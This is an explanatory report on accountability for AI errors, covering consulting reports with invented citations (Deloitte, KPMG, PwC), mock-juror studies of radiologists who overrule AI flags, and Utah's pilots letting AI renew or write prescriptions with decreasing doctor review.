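| Date in 2025 | Told to | What Deloitte said |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Employment department | Apologised for poorly transcribed citations |
| 2 September | Department of Finance | AI tools had caused the errors; staff had reviewed the output but missed some |
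| 26 September | Employment department | Sent a corrected report that disclosed the use of AI to analyse computer code |
| 14 October | Employment department | The chief executive apologised because staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" |

The employment department complained on 8 September that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. The department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse code, but not to write references, and Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had broken the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte's covering letter shows that the new note on AI in the corrected report recorded only the code analysis, which the department already knew about and which had not caused the errors.

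Deloitte's September and October accounts are also hard to reconcile. In September, the firm told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training. In its October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had not followed the proper process. The later account favours the firm over its staff, because it implies that the process was sound.

### What Deloitte lost

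The department demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. The size of the refund depended on how the contract split the payments, so a smaller last instalment would have meant a smaller refund for the same errors. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens wanted the whole fee back.

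Even so, a refund of this size should be enough to make a firm check its references. Suppose checking them all costs A$5,000 in staff time. The refund alone would justify the check if a firm that skipped it had more than about a 5% chance of paying it. Presumably, Deloitte's staff either did not expect the tool to invent anything or each assumed that someone else would check, as the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* did.

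Future government work was probably worth far more to Deloitte than the refund. The Department of Finance began investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, and asked other agencies about the quality of the firm's work. The department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

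There is no public sign that Deloitte lost a contract as a result. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for senators, noted that agencies had reported no breaches of the code on consulting contracts worth A$2 million or more, but Deloitte's A$440,000 contract fell below that threshold. The briefing also lists at least four larger Deloitte contracts that were active in the second half of 2025, worth A$26.8 million together, including one with the Department of Finance itself. Most or all of these may predate the scandal, so they do not show that Deloitte kept winning work.

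The Department of Finance has been much tougher on a smaller supplier. In August 2024 it suspended McNair yellowSquares from its panel of approved consultants for a year, over incidents that an independent review blamed on an employee who had ignored company policy. The employee was fired and the managing director resigned. McNair's incidents may have been more serious than Deloitte's, but the government clearly has a sanction that would hurt Deloitte and has not publicly used it.

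Natalie James, the head of the employment department, believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI output, but did not know how many. Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) describes the partner in charge as "retiring". Deloitte has not publicly named anyone it disciplined, whereas courts name the lawyers they sanction for the same kind of error.

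### Deloitte's health report in Canada

Deloitte's Canadian firm had made a similar mistake before the Australian one came to light. In May 2025 the province of Newfoundland and Labrador released the firm's 526-page plan to address its shortage of doctors and nurses, which had cost nearly C$1.6 million. In November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist. Some named real researchers as authors, one of whom had never worked with three of her supposed co-authors (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

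Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations". It said it would correct the citations and that it stood by its recommendations. The Independent reported in *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* that the firm did not answer questions about a refund. There is no public sign that it has paid one.

A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which can suspend a firm's licence. The regulator opened an investigation but dropped it in May 2026 because it lacked jurisdiction. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) explains that the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that the regulator does not register. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered but had no part in the work. Bruce objected that the consultants benefit from the accounting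 firm's reputation without accepting the rules that accountants must follow. The report was branded only "Deloitte" until the small print on its last page.

Canada's federal government kept a separate C$1.1 million contract with Deloitte, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors*. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* (2026) lists a new C$471,888 contract with Deloitte LLP, signed in March 2026.

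### KPMG and PwC

No client paid for the KPMG and PwC reports. Firms give such reports away to advertise their expertise, so KPMG and PwC had no fee to refund and risked only their reputations.

KPMG published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, examined the report in June 2026. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. To support its claim that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, KPMG cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their use of AI incorrectly. KPMG withdrew the report and began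 an investigation, according to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026).

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series then examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four citations met GPTZero's definition of an invented one, but many others did not support the claims they were cited for. In one report, PwC promoted a product called "Citizen Pulse" and said the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. GPTZero found no evidence that any of them were. When the findings came out in the summer of 2026, PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*.

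GPTZero profits from finding these errors, and it counts a real source with the wrong title as a possible hallucination. But the *Financial Times* verified its findings on both firms. Neither firm is known to have lost a client or disciplined anyone.

### Contract terms and disclosure clauses

A client can sue a consulting firm for breach of contract or negligence, but suing over invented references would rarely be worthwhile if the advice itself was sound. People outside the contract have even less protection. The system Deloitte reviewed in Australia suspended the payments of more than 280,000 people in the first three months of 2025, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte accepted "no duty of care" to anyone except the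 government.

Australian government contracts also require suppliers to report their own breaches of the code of conduct and other events that could embarrass the government. This requirement works badly when the supplier does not know about an error or does not think it is serious. The Department of Finance learned of Deloitte's errors from the press, and Deloitte then told the department that the errors could not have the kind of "material adverse impact" that the contract covered.

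Governments have since tightened their contracts. Newfoundland and Labrador added AI provisions to its templates ten days after *The Independent*'s story and extended them in January 2026. Bidders must now declare every intended use of AI, and the province can refuse or audit it, according to *The Independent*'s *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to declare AI use in advance, paNOW reports. In Australia, new templates from the Department of Finance let an agency forbid AI or consent to it. A supplier with consent may use only tools approved by the agency, and must check their output and keep detailed records.

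These new clauses would have made Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI a clear breach of contract, and the records would have made the breach easier to prove. But the fake books might still have gone unnoticed, because the clauses leave the checking to the supplier. Deloitte already had a policy of telling clients about AI and trained its staff to check output against the sources, and the staff did neither properly.

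### Whether reputation is enough

The case for relying on reputation is that consulting firms sell little else. Eddie Senatore, a former Deloitte partner, told Accounting Times that accounting services are a "credence good", meaning that buyers cannot easily judge their quality. Clients therefore pay extra for a trusted name, and a firm that damages its name should lose a lot of money. Senatore thinks the scandals have already made it easier for smaller firms to compete.

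But a buyer who cannot judge quality can punish poor work only if someone else points it out. Neither government noticed the false references in the work it had paid for. An academic found the errors in Australia because he happened to know his colleagues' books, and a small newsroom found those in Canada by checking. KPMG's report was public for more than seven months before GPTZero exposed it. All these reports were published, but much consulting work goes only to the client, so outsiders cannot spot fake sources in it. The known cases are probably a small fraction of the total.

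Clients also have reasons to play down errors once they are public, since they chose the firm and may already have acted on its advice. Both governments said the errors did not affect the substance of Deloitte's work. In Newfoundland and Labrador, officials showed Deloitte a draft of their reply to *The Independent*, and the firm asked for a small edit. The health department told Brake that it had consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of its review.

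The governments may be right about the substance of the reports. The province says that the most valuable part of its plan is a model for forecasting staff needs, which did not depend on the false citations. If so, a modest penalty is reasonable. But if a firm can delete a source and leave the recommendation unchanged, the recommendation probably never relied much on that source. Rudge called the references to his colleagues "tokens of legitimacy" that Deloitte had cited without reading.

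A dissatisfied government that wants a very large firm also has few alternatives, since GPTZero has found invented references at all of the Big Four. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* mentions the fourth case, an EY Canada report with made-up sources. Because the firms have all had similar scandals, none is at much of a disadvantage to the others.

The dates give some evidence on whether one firm's embarrassment makes others more careful. Deloitte's refund made international news on 7 October 2025, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) dates KPMG's report to 28 October. KPMG had probably written most of it by then, but three weeks was enough time to check 45 references. Deloitte's Canadian report stayed online with its false citations for three months after the Australian story broke, although Deloitte's Canadian and Australian firms are separate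 companies.

The firms say they take accuracy seriously and are improving. Deloitte Canada said it was "committed to continually evolving" its AI governance, and PwC pointed to its existing quality controls, but none of them has described a new check in these statements. The firms may have made changes privately, and Deloitte very likely has, but outsiders cannot tell whether its references are now more reliable.

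A client such as a government could easily check for invented references by requiring a link to or a copy of every source and checking a random sample before paying the last instalment. An official with no expertise in welfare law could have discovered that the two books attributed to Crawford did not exist.

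## Radiologists who disagree with an AI's reading

When an AI system marks a brain scan as showing a bleed, the radiologist has no quick way to check whether it is right. They can look at the images again, but if they still disagree, they must choose between their own judgement and the software's. If they reject a correct warning, the patient may die or end up disabled, and the patient or the family may sue. The threat of a lawsuit could make radiologists look more carefully, but it could also make them go along with the software when they think it is wrong.

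### How a malpractice claim works

A malpractice claim is a negligence claim against a professional such as a doctor, so the patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm.

A lawsuit filed in Maine in May 2026, which has no reported connection to AI, illustrates all four elements. According to Radiology Business' *Snowbird couple sues radiologist, claiming he missed signs of an impending stroke*, a 63-year-old man went to hospital after fainting and had a CT scan of the blood vessels in his head and neck. Fourteen minutes after the scan ended, a radiologist signed a report saying a key artery showed no narrowing. The hospital attributed the fainting to dehydration and sent him home, and he had a stroke that evening.

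The radiologist owed the man a duty because he interpreted the man's scan. The man and his wife say the radiologist breached it, because a competent radiologist would have seen a clot and warned the emergency staff at once. To prove causation, they must show that a correct report would have led to treatment in time to prevent the stroke. The harm is a permanent injury and large medical bills. None of the defendants answered a newspaper's questions about the case.

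Breach is often hard to judge in a missed diagnosis, because good radiologists also overlook things. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates understandable misses from negligent ones, and quotes Leonard Berlin on why juries struggle with the difference. Once somebody points out an abnormality on an image, Berlin wrote, even lay jurors can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a trained doctor who did not. An AI flag probably makes this worse for the defence, because the software marked the abnormality when the radiologist could still have acted on it.

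A single reading is very unlikely to lead to a malpractice claim. Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* cites Ben Strong, chief medical officer of vRad, a company whose radiologists read scans for hospitals. He puts the average at about one claim per 100,000 studies, or one every seven years. But awards can be very large. AuntMinnie's *Misread CT leads to $23M malpractice award* describes a Maine jury's award of $23.1 million to a man left paralysed after a radiologist missed a piece of bone pressing on his spine.

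### Why the claim reaches the doctor or hospital first

The couple in Maine sued the radiologist, the hospital and the practice that supplied him. If an AI system had also misread the scan, they would probably still have sued those three first, because a doctor's duty to a patient is settled law and the patient has no direct relationship with the software company. American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). It quotes the law professor Brian Sheppard, who says that software companies "do not typically have much exposure".

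Contracts help keep liability with doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. Any developer can put a similar sentence in its licence. Some contracts also contain indemnification clauses, which make one party cover the other's legal losses. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest body representing American doctors, has proposed a liability framework that targets vendors' use of these clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

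A patient who sues the developer faces further obstacles. According to *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, a guide from the malpractice insurer Indigo, American courts have traditionally not treated software as a product, so strict liability may not apply. The patient might then have to prove that the developer was careless and that this led to the wrong output. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that causation is hard to establish when nobody can explain how the system reached its result.

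Developers' legal position may be getting weaker. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

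In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. Elish made much the same argument about moral crumple zones.

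### Why experiments stand in for court decisions

No known court decision depends on a radiologist's use of AI, and experts told Bettelheim that the field has few precedents of any kind. Precedents may just take time to appear. Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first suit over CT scanning came eight years after the technology was introduced, and the first over MRI came four years after. If AI follows the same trend, patients have probably already brought claims that involve it.

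The public might never hear of lawsuits against radiologists who disagreed with an AI. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the record, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore written imaginary cases, known as vignettes, and asked members of the public to act as jurors. Their answers matter even for cases that settle, because both sides negotiate based partly on what a jury would probably decide, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

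### Two missed diagnoses and five versions of the facts

In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* with about 1,300 mock jurors, which AuntMinnie describes in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another of 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. In both stories, the patient was seriously harmed and the radiologist was sued.

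Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. The first did not mention AI. In two others, the AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two it had found it. One version in each pair also gave an error rate for the AI. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

| What jurors read | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: lung cancer |
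|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; it wrongly clears 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every row. When the AI had found it, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". When the AI had missed it too, the share was only 6 points lower than with no AI for the bleed and 2 points lower for the cancer, differences that could easily be due to chance.

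Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in all four comparisons, but much more in the brain-bleed case than in the cancer case. When jurors in the brain-bleed case learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the penalty disappeared. Bernstein and his colleagues suggest that reminding people that the software is imperfect makes them more forgiving of the radiologist. "People often fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic", he said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

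That explanation fits the false-alarm rate better than it fits the 1% figure. A system that is correct on 99% of the scans it clears sounds very good, so jurors may have reasoned that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

Jurors may also have read too much into the 50% rate. A flag that is right half the time is a strong warning, even if 50% sounds like a coin toss. If 5% of the scans in an emergency department show a bleed, a flagged scan is ten times as likely as the average scan to show one. A radiologist who knew this would have good reason to look again carefully, and it is not obvious that the statistic should excuse one who did not.

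### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein and several of the same colleagues published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 on whether how the radiologist had worked made a difference. The abstract of the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous to someone with a bleed, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

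The 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Found a breach of duty | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the AI flag | 106 of 142 | 74.7% |
| Before and after the AI flag | 74 of 140 | 52.9% |

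The second reading made no difference to the patient, but it cut the share of jurors who found a breach by 22 percentage points. Carey notes that the resulting share was close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI. Carey also suggests that jurors were penalising doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but that cannot be right, because the radiologist rejected the finding in both versions. It seems more likely that jurors thought one look was too little to justify overruling a warning.

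In the second version, the radiologist both looked at the images twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either change could have impressed the jurors, and the experiment does not show which did. The difference matters to a practice because looking twice does not help against automation bias if the radiologist has seen the AI's answer from the start. The AI was also correct in both versions, so the study does not show how jurors would treat a double reading when the AI had missed the bleed too.

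### Treatment advice in the United States and Germany

Lay juries decide malpractice cases in the United States, while in Germany judges decide them and usually rely heavily on a court-appointed independent medical expert. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared the people whose judgments would matter in each system. Their final sample included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians from four university hospitals. The study was published in September 2026, but the laypeople answered in 2023 and the physicians in 2023 and 2024, before most people had today's experience of AI.

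In the story, which came from the 2021 study by Tobia and colleagues, a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one (five times the standard in the original study) for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her physician accepts or rejects the advice, and she is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

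The table gives the average ratings, with those of Tobia and colleagues, who surveyed Americans in March 2020, in the first column. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. (The journal prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

| AI advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
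| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants in all three newer samples rated a physician who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. For non-standard advice, Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings for accepting and rejecting "statistically equivalent", but their threshold for equivalence was loose. It allowed a gap of 0.7 to 0.8 points, about as large as the biggest difference they found between accepting and rejecting in any sample.

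Comparing a physician who accepts an AI's standard advice with one who rejects it exaggerates the effect of the AI, because the second physician also departs from normal practice. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is fairer. In 2023, American participants rated a physician who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had recommended another, a drop of 0.42 points. Among German physicians, the drop was only 0.24 points, which could be due to chance.

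The ratings suggest that following standard care still protects a doctor, but less so if the AI advised against it. This goes against an earlier view among legal scholars. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises an analysis concluding that the law shields doctors who follow the standard of care, so AI is safest as a tool for confirming what they already meant to do.

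Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Among Americans, the incentive seems to have shrunk. For the standard dose, the same comparison gives a gap of 1.22 points in 2020, about three times the gap in 2023. The two surveys recruited and screened people differently, so part of the fall may not be real, but these figures don't suggest that the penalty for rejecting AI advice is growing.

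### What happens when a radiologist overrides the AI

When an AI flags a brain scan and the radiologist sees nothing wrong, the radiologist can override the flag or follow it, and the AI can be right or wrong.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist overrides the flag | The patient is harmed; 73% to 79% of mock jurors side against the radiologist | The patient avoids needless tests or treatment, and nobody sues |
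| Radiologist follows the flag | The patient gets the right treatment | The patient has needless tests or the wrong treatment; a lawsuit is possible but less likely |

If a radiologist overrides 1,000 flags and is right about 995 of them, 995 patients avoid a false diagnosis, and most never learn that the software flagged their images. The other five have an abnormality that the software found and the radiologist missed. They can sue, and the AI's flag will be their best evidence. Some hospitals store AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A court hearing these five cases has no occasion to hear about the 995 correct decisions.

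Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in the Penn State article that radiologists are under pressure to go along with the software, since a doctor who contradicts it and turns out to be wrong will have that held against them. Following the flag is safer for the radiologist, but patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare. This practice, which doctors call defensive medicine, can also do physical harm. If the radiologist in the t-PA story had gone along with a false alarm, a stroke patient might have gone without a drug they needed.

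When the AI clears a scan, however, a radiologist who agrees and misses an abnormality gets little protection, since 50% of mock jurors in the brain-bleed case and 64% in the cancer case still sided with the patient. The threat of liability therefore encourages radiologists to look for abnormalities the AI has missed, but discourages them from correcting its false alarms. A lawyer who looks up a citation does not face this problem, because the check has a definite answer and nobody can sue the lawyer for deleting a case that does not exist.

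The AMA's proposals could add to the pressure on radiologists to defer to AI. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants hospitals and vendors to be held responsible when a hospital requires the product. This would be fair to doctors who could not check the output, and it would give developers more reason to reduce errors. But a doctor who follows the AI's advice is more obviously using the product "as intended" than one who overrides it. If the law protected only the first, the difference in their legal risk would grow. Legislators could avoid this by also protecting doctors who record a sensible reason for disagreeing.

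### How far to trust the vignettes

Mock jurors in these studies read a vignette that takes a few minutes, while a malpractice trial can last for weeks. They did not see the scan, hear expert witnesses for each side or argue with other jurors. The percentages describe individual opinions, so they do not predict how often a jury of such people would find against a radiologist.

The largest penalties also come from versions in which jurors knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. A competent defence lawyer would try to tell the jury how often the software raises false alarms, and Sheppard expects such evidence to be relevant in court. The row of the first table that includes the false-alarm rate may therefore be the fairest guide. In that row, the penalty vanished for the brain bleed and about half of it remained for the cancer. The patient's lawyer, though, would look for statistics that made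 the software seem better.

In every story, the patient has already been harmed. That suits a study of lawsuits, but a radiologist deciding what to do about a flag does not know whether the patient will be harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that the total legal risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of blame if harm occurs. A radiologist who is confident that the AI is wrong may still face less legal risk by overriding it, because if the radiologist is right, the patient is not injured and has no reason to sue.

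The main limitation of these experiments is that they measure how people judge doctors, and nobody in them was reading scans under threat of a lawsuit. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small experiment at one site, came closer. It gave radiologists chest X-rays with AI results that were sometimes wrong, and varied whether those results would stay in the patient's file. But the radiologists knew that it was research and that no mistake could have legal consequences. Fear of lawsuits is common. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named it as a source of stress. This fear could plausibly make them defer to AI, but that is still a guess.

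### Recording an independent reading

The follow-up study suggests a fairly simple remedy, in which the radiologist reads the scan and records an opinion before seeing the AI's. If the case later goes to court, the record shows that the radiologist exercised independent judgement. This order should also reduce automation bias, because the radiologist cannot rely on an answer they have not seen. Bernstein and his colleagues presume that diagnoses would become more accurate, but they did not test this.

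vRad already does something similar. Strong told Carey that the company runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, to avoid biasing the reading. If the AI's result differs from the report, a second radiologist looks at the case and may send it back. The first radiologist always decides whether to change the report.

A recorded first reading can also hurt the radiologist. If it mentions a possible bleed and the radiologist dismisses it after the AI clears the scan, the patient's lawyer will have written proof that the radiologist saw the problem and deferred to the AI. Some radiologists may prefer not to record a first reading for this reason. But the legal risk benefits patients because it gives radiologists a reason to stand by a correct first impression, whereas AI flags alone push them to defer to the AI.

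The records would also be useful outside court. A hospital could compare first readings, AI results and final diagnoses to work out how often its radiologists overruled the software and how often they were right to do so. It could then calculate a catch rate, which it can't get from malpractice claims because those come only from patients who were harmed.

The main drawback of reading a scan twice is that it takes longer. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices will likely have to weigh the extra time against lower liability when the radiologist misses something. Radiologists can seldom make that choice alone, because the hospital or practice decides how many scans each person must read in a shift and whether the AI's result appears before or after the first reading.

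## AI prescribing in Utah and the insurance of AI errors

In the radiology cases, a doctor looked at every scan. Utah has begun to let AI systems make some medical decisions that no doctor checks beforehand, and it is removing the doctors' review in stages. Once nobody reviews a prescription, a patient harmed by an error in it has no reviewer to blame and has to turn to the company and its insurer.

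### How the doctors step back

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The agency that regulates the industry must consent, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient photographs the pill bottle, answers questions about side effects and other medicines, and pays $4. The service covers about 190 drugs for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The two sides signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

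On 5 October 2026 the state also approved a pilot by Nolla Health, whose system writes new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In both pilots, a doctor approves everything at first.

| Doctor's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
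| Approves each one before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Checks each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

In the second stage, the patient may already have taken the medicine when the doctor reviews the decision, so catching an error can limit the harm but may not prevent it. In the third stage, doctors don't see most prescriptions unless the AI refers them or the patient or a pharmacist asks for a doctor.

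The Doctronic column comes from the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule of 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug. The list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before the doctors stepped back. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is barely more than one patient per drug.

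The state told doctors that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the second stage. The contract lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often its doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. State officials therefore have to decide what counts as safe enough.

### Who is liable at each stage

State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

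In the Doctronic contract, the state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice. It also excuses the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it. The division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, the court removed William Lunsford from a case over motions that carried his name but that he had barely read.

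Under Utah's contract with Doctronic, harmed users can still seek a legal remedy from the company, which must protect the state agencies from any resulting losses. The contract does not divide liability between Doctronic and its doctors, so ordinary negligence law presumably does.

As long as a doctor approves every prescription, a patient harmed by a careless approval could sue both the doctor and the company. The disciplinary waiver probably would not protect that doctor, since it covers people who are "solely" the named prescriber. A doctor who checks prescriptions afterwards could be liable for missing an error, but only for harm that a prompt warning would have prevented. If a prescription falls outside the sample doctors review, only the company, and perhaps the pharmacist who dispensed the drug, could be liable.

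Suing Doctronic may be difficult. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by researchers who read the company's terms of service. In them, Doctronic caps damages, requires individual arbitration and denies that its service creates a doctor–patient relationship. That denial could make it harder to show that a doctor owed the patient a duty. The missing medical record could also weaken the patient's case, although Doctronic has promised to log each step of the AI's decisions.

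Nolla's contract is better for patients than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" from the AI's outputs, and the state reviews the terms before launch. Doctronic's contract has no such ban. Nolla might still be able to require arbitration, since that changes who decides a claim without limiting how much the company can owe.

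Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, though Doctronic's contract with the state does not mention any. Nolla must have the "financial resources" to run its system responsibly, but it is unclear whether it has malpractice insurance for the AI.

### What the companies report, and what doctors object to

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report showing how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints and any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". That limit is a weakness, because a patient who slowly gets worse on the wrong dose may never connect the decline with a renewal. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot fix the breach, the state can end the agreement and enforce the normal rules.

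In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor (TechTarget). Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company benefits from high agreement because that lets the pilot move to its next stage. The state has since begun an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians.

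Doctronic now claims 97% agreement and no adverse events. But according to Nonalgorithmic, data that journalists obtained from the state for January to September 2026 include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. Patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If the doctors had reviewed about 600 renewals, 13 would be roughly 2%. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, and an earlier status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements up to that point from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

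Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and said that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. That was a good argument in April, but it will no longer apply once doctors stop reviewing every refill.

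The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the tool is safe to use independently. One reason is that a doctor who sees only what the AI saw will tend to miss the same things. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the pilot excluded drugs requiring regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the contract's drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests to be used safely. The AI asks patients whether they have had their tests, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found no public evidence that it can see the results.

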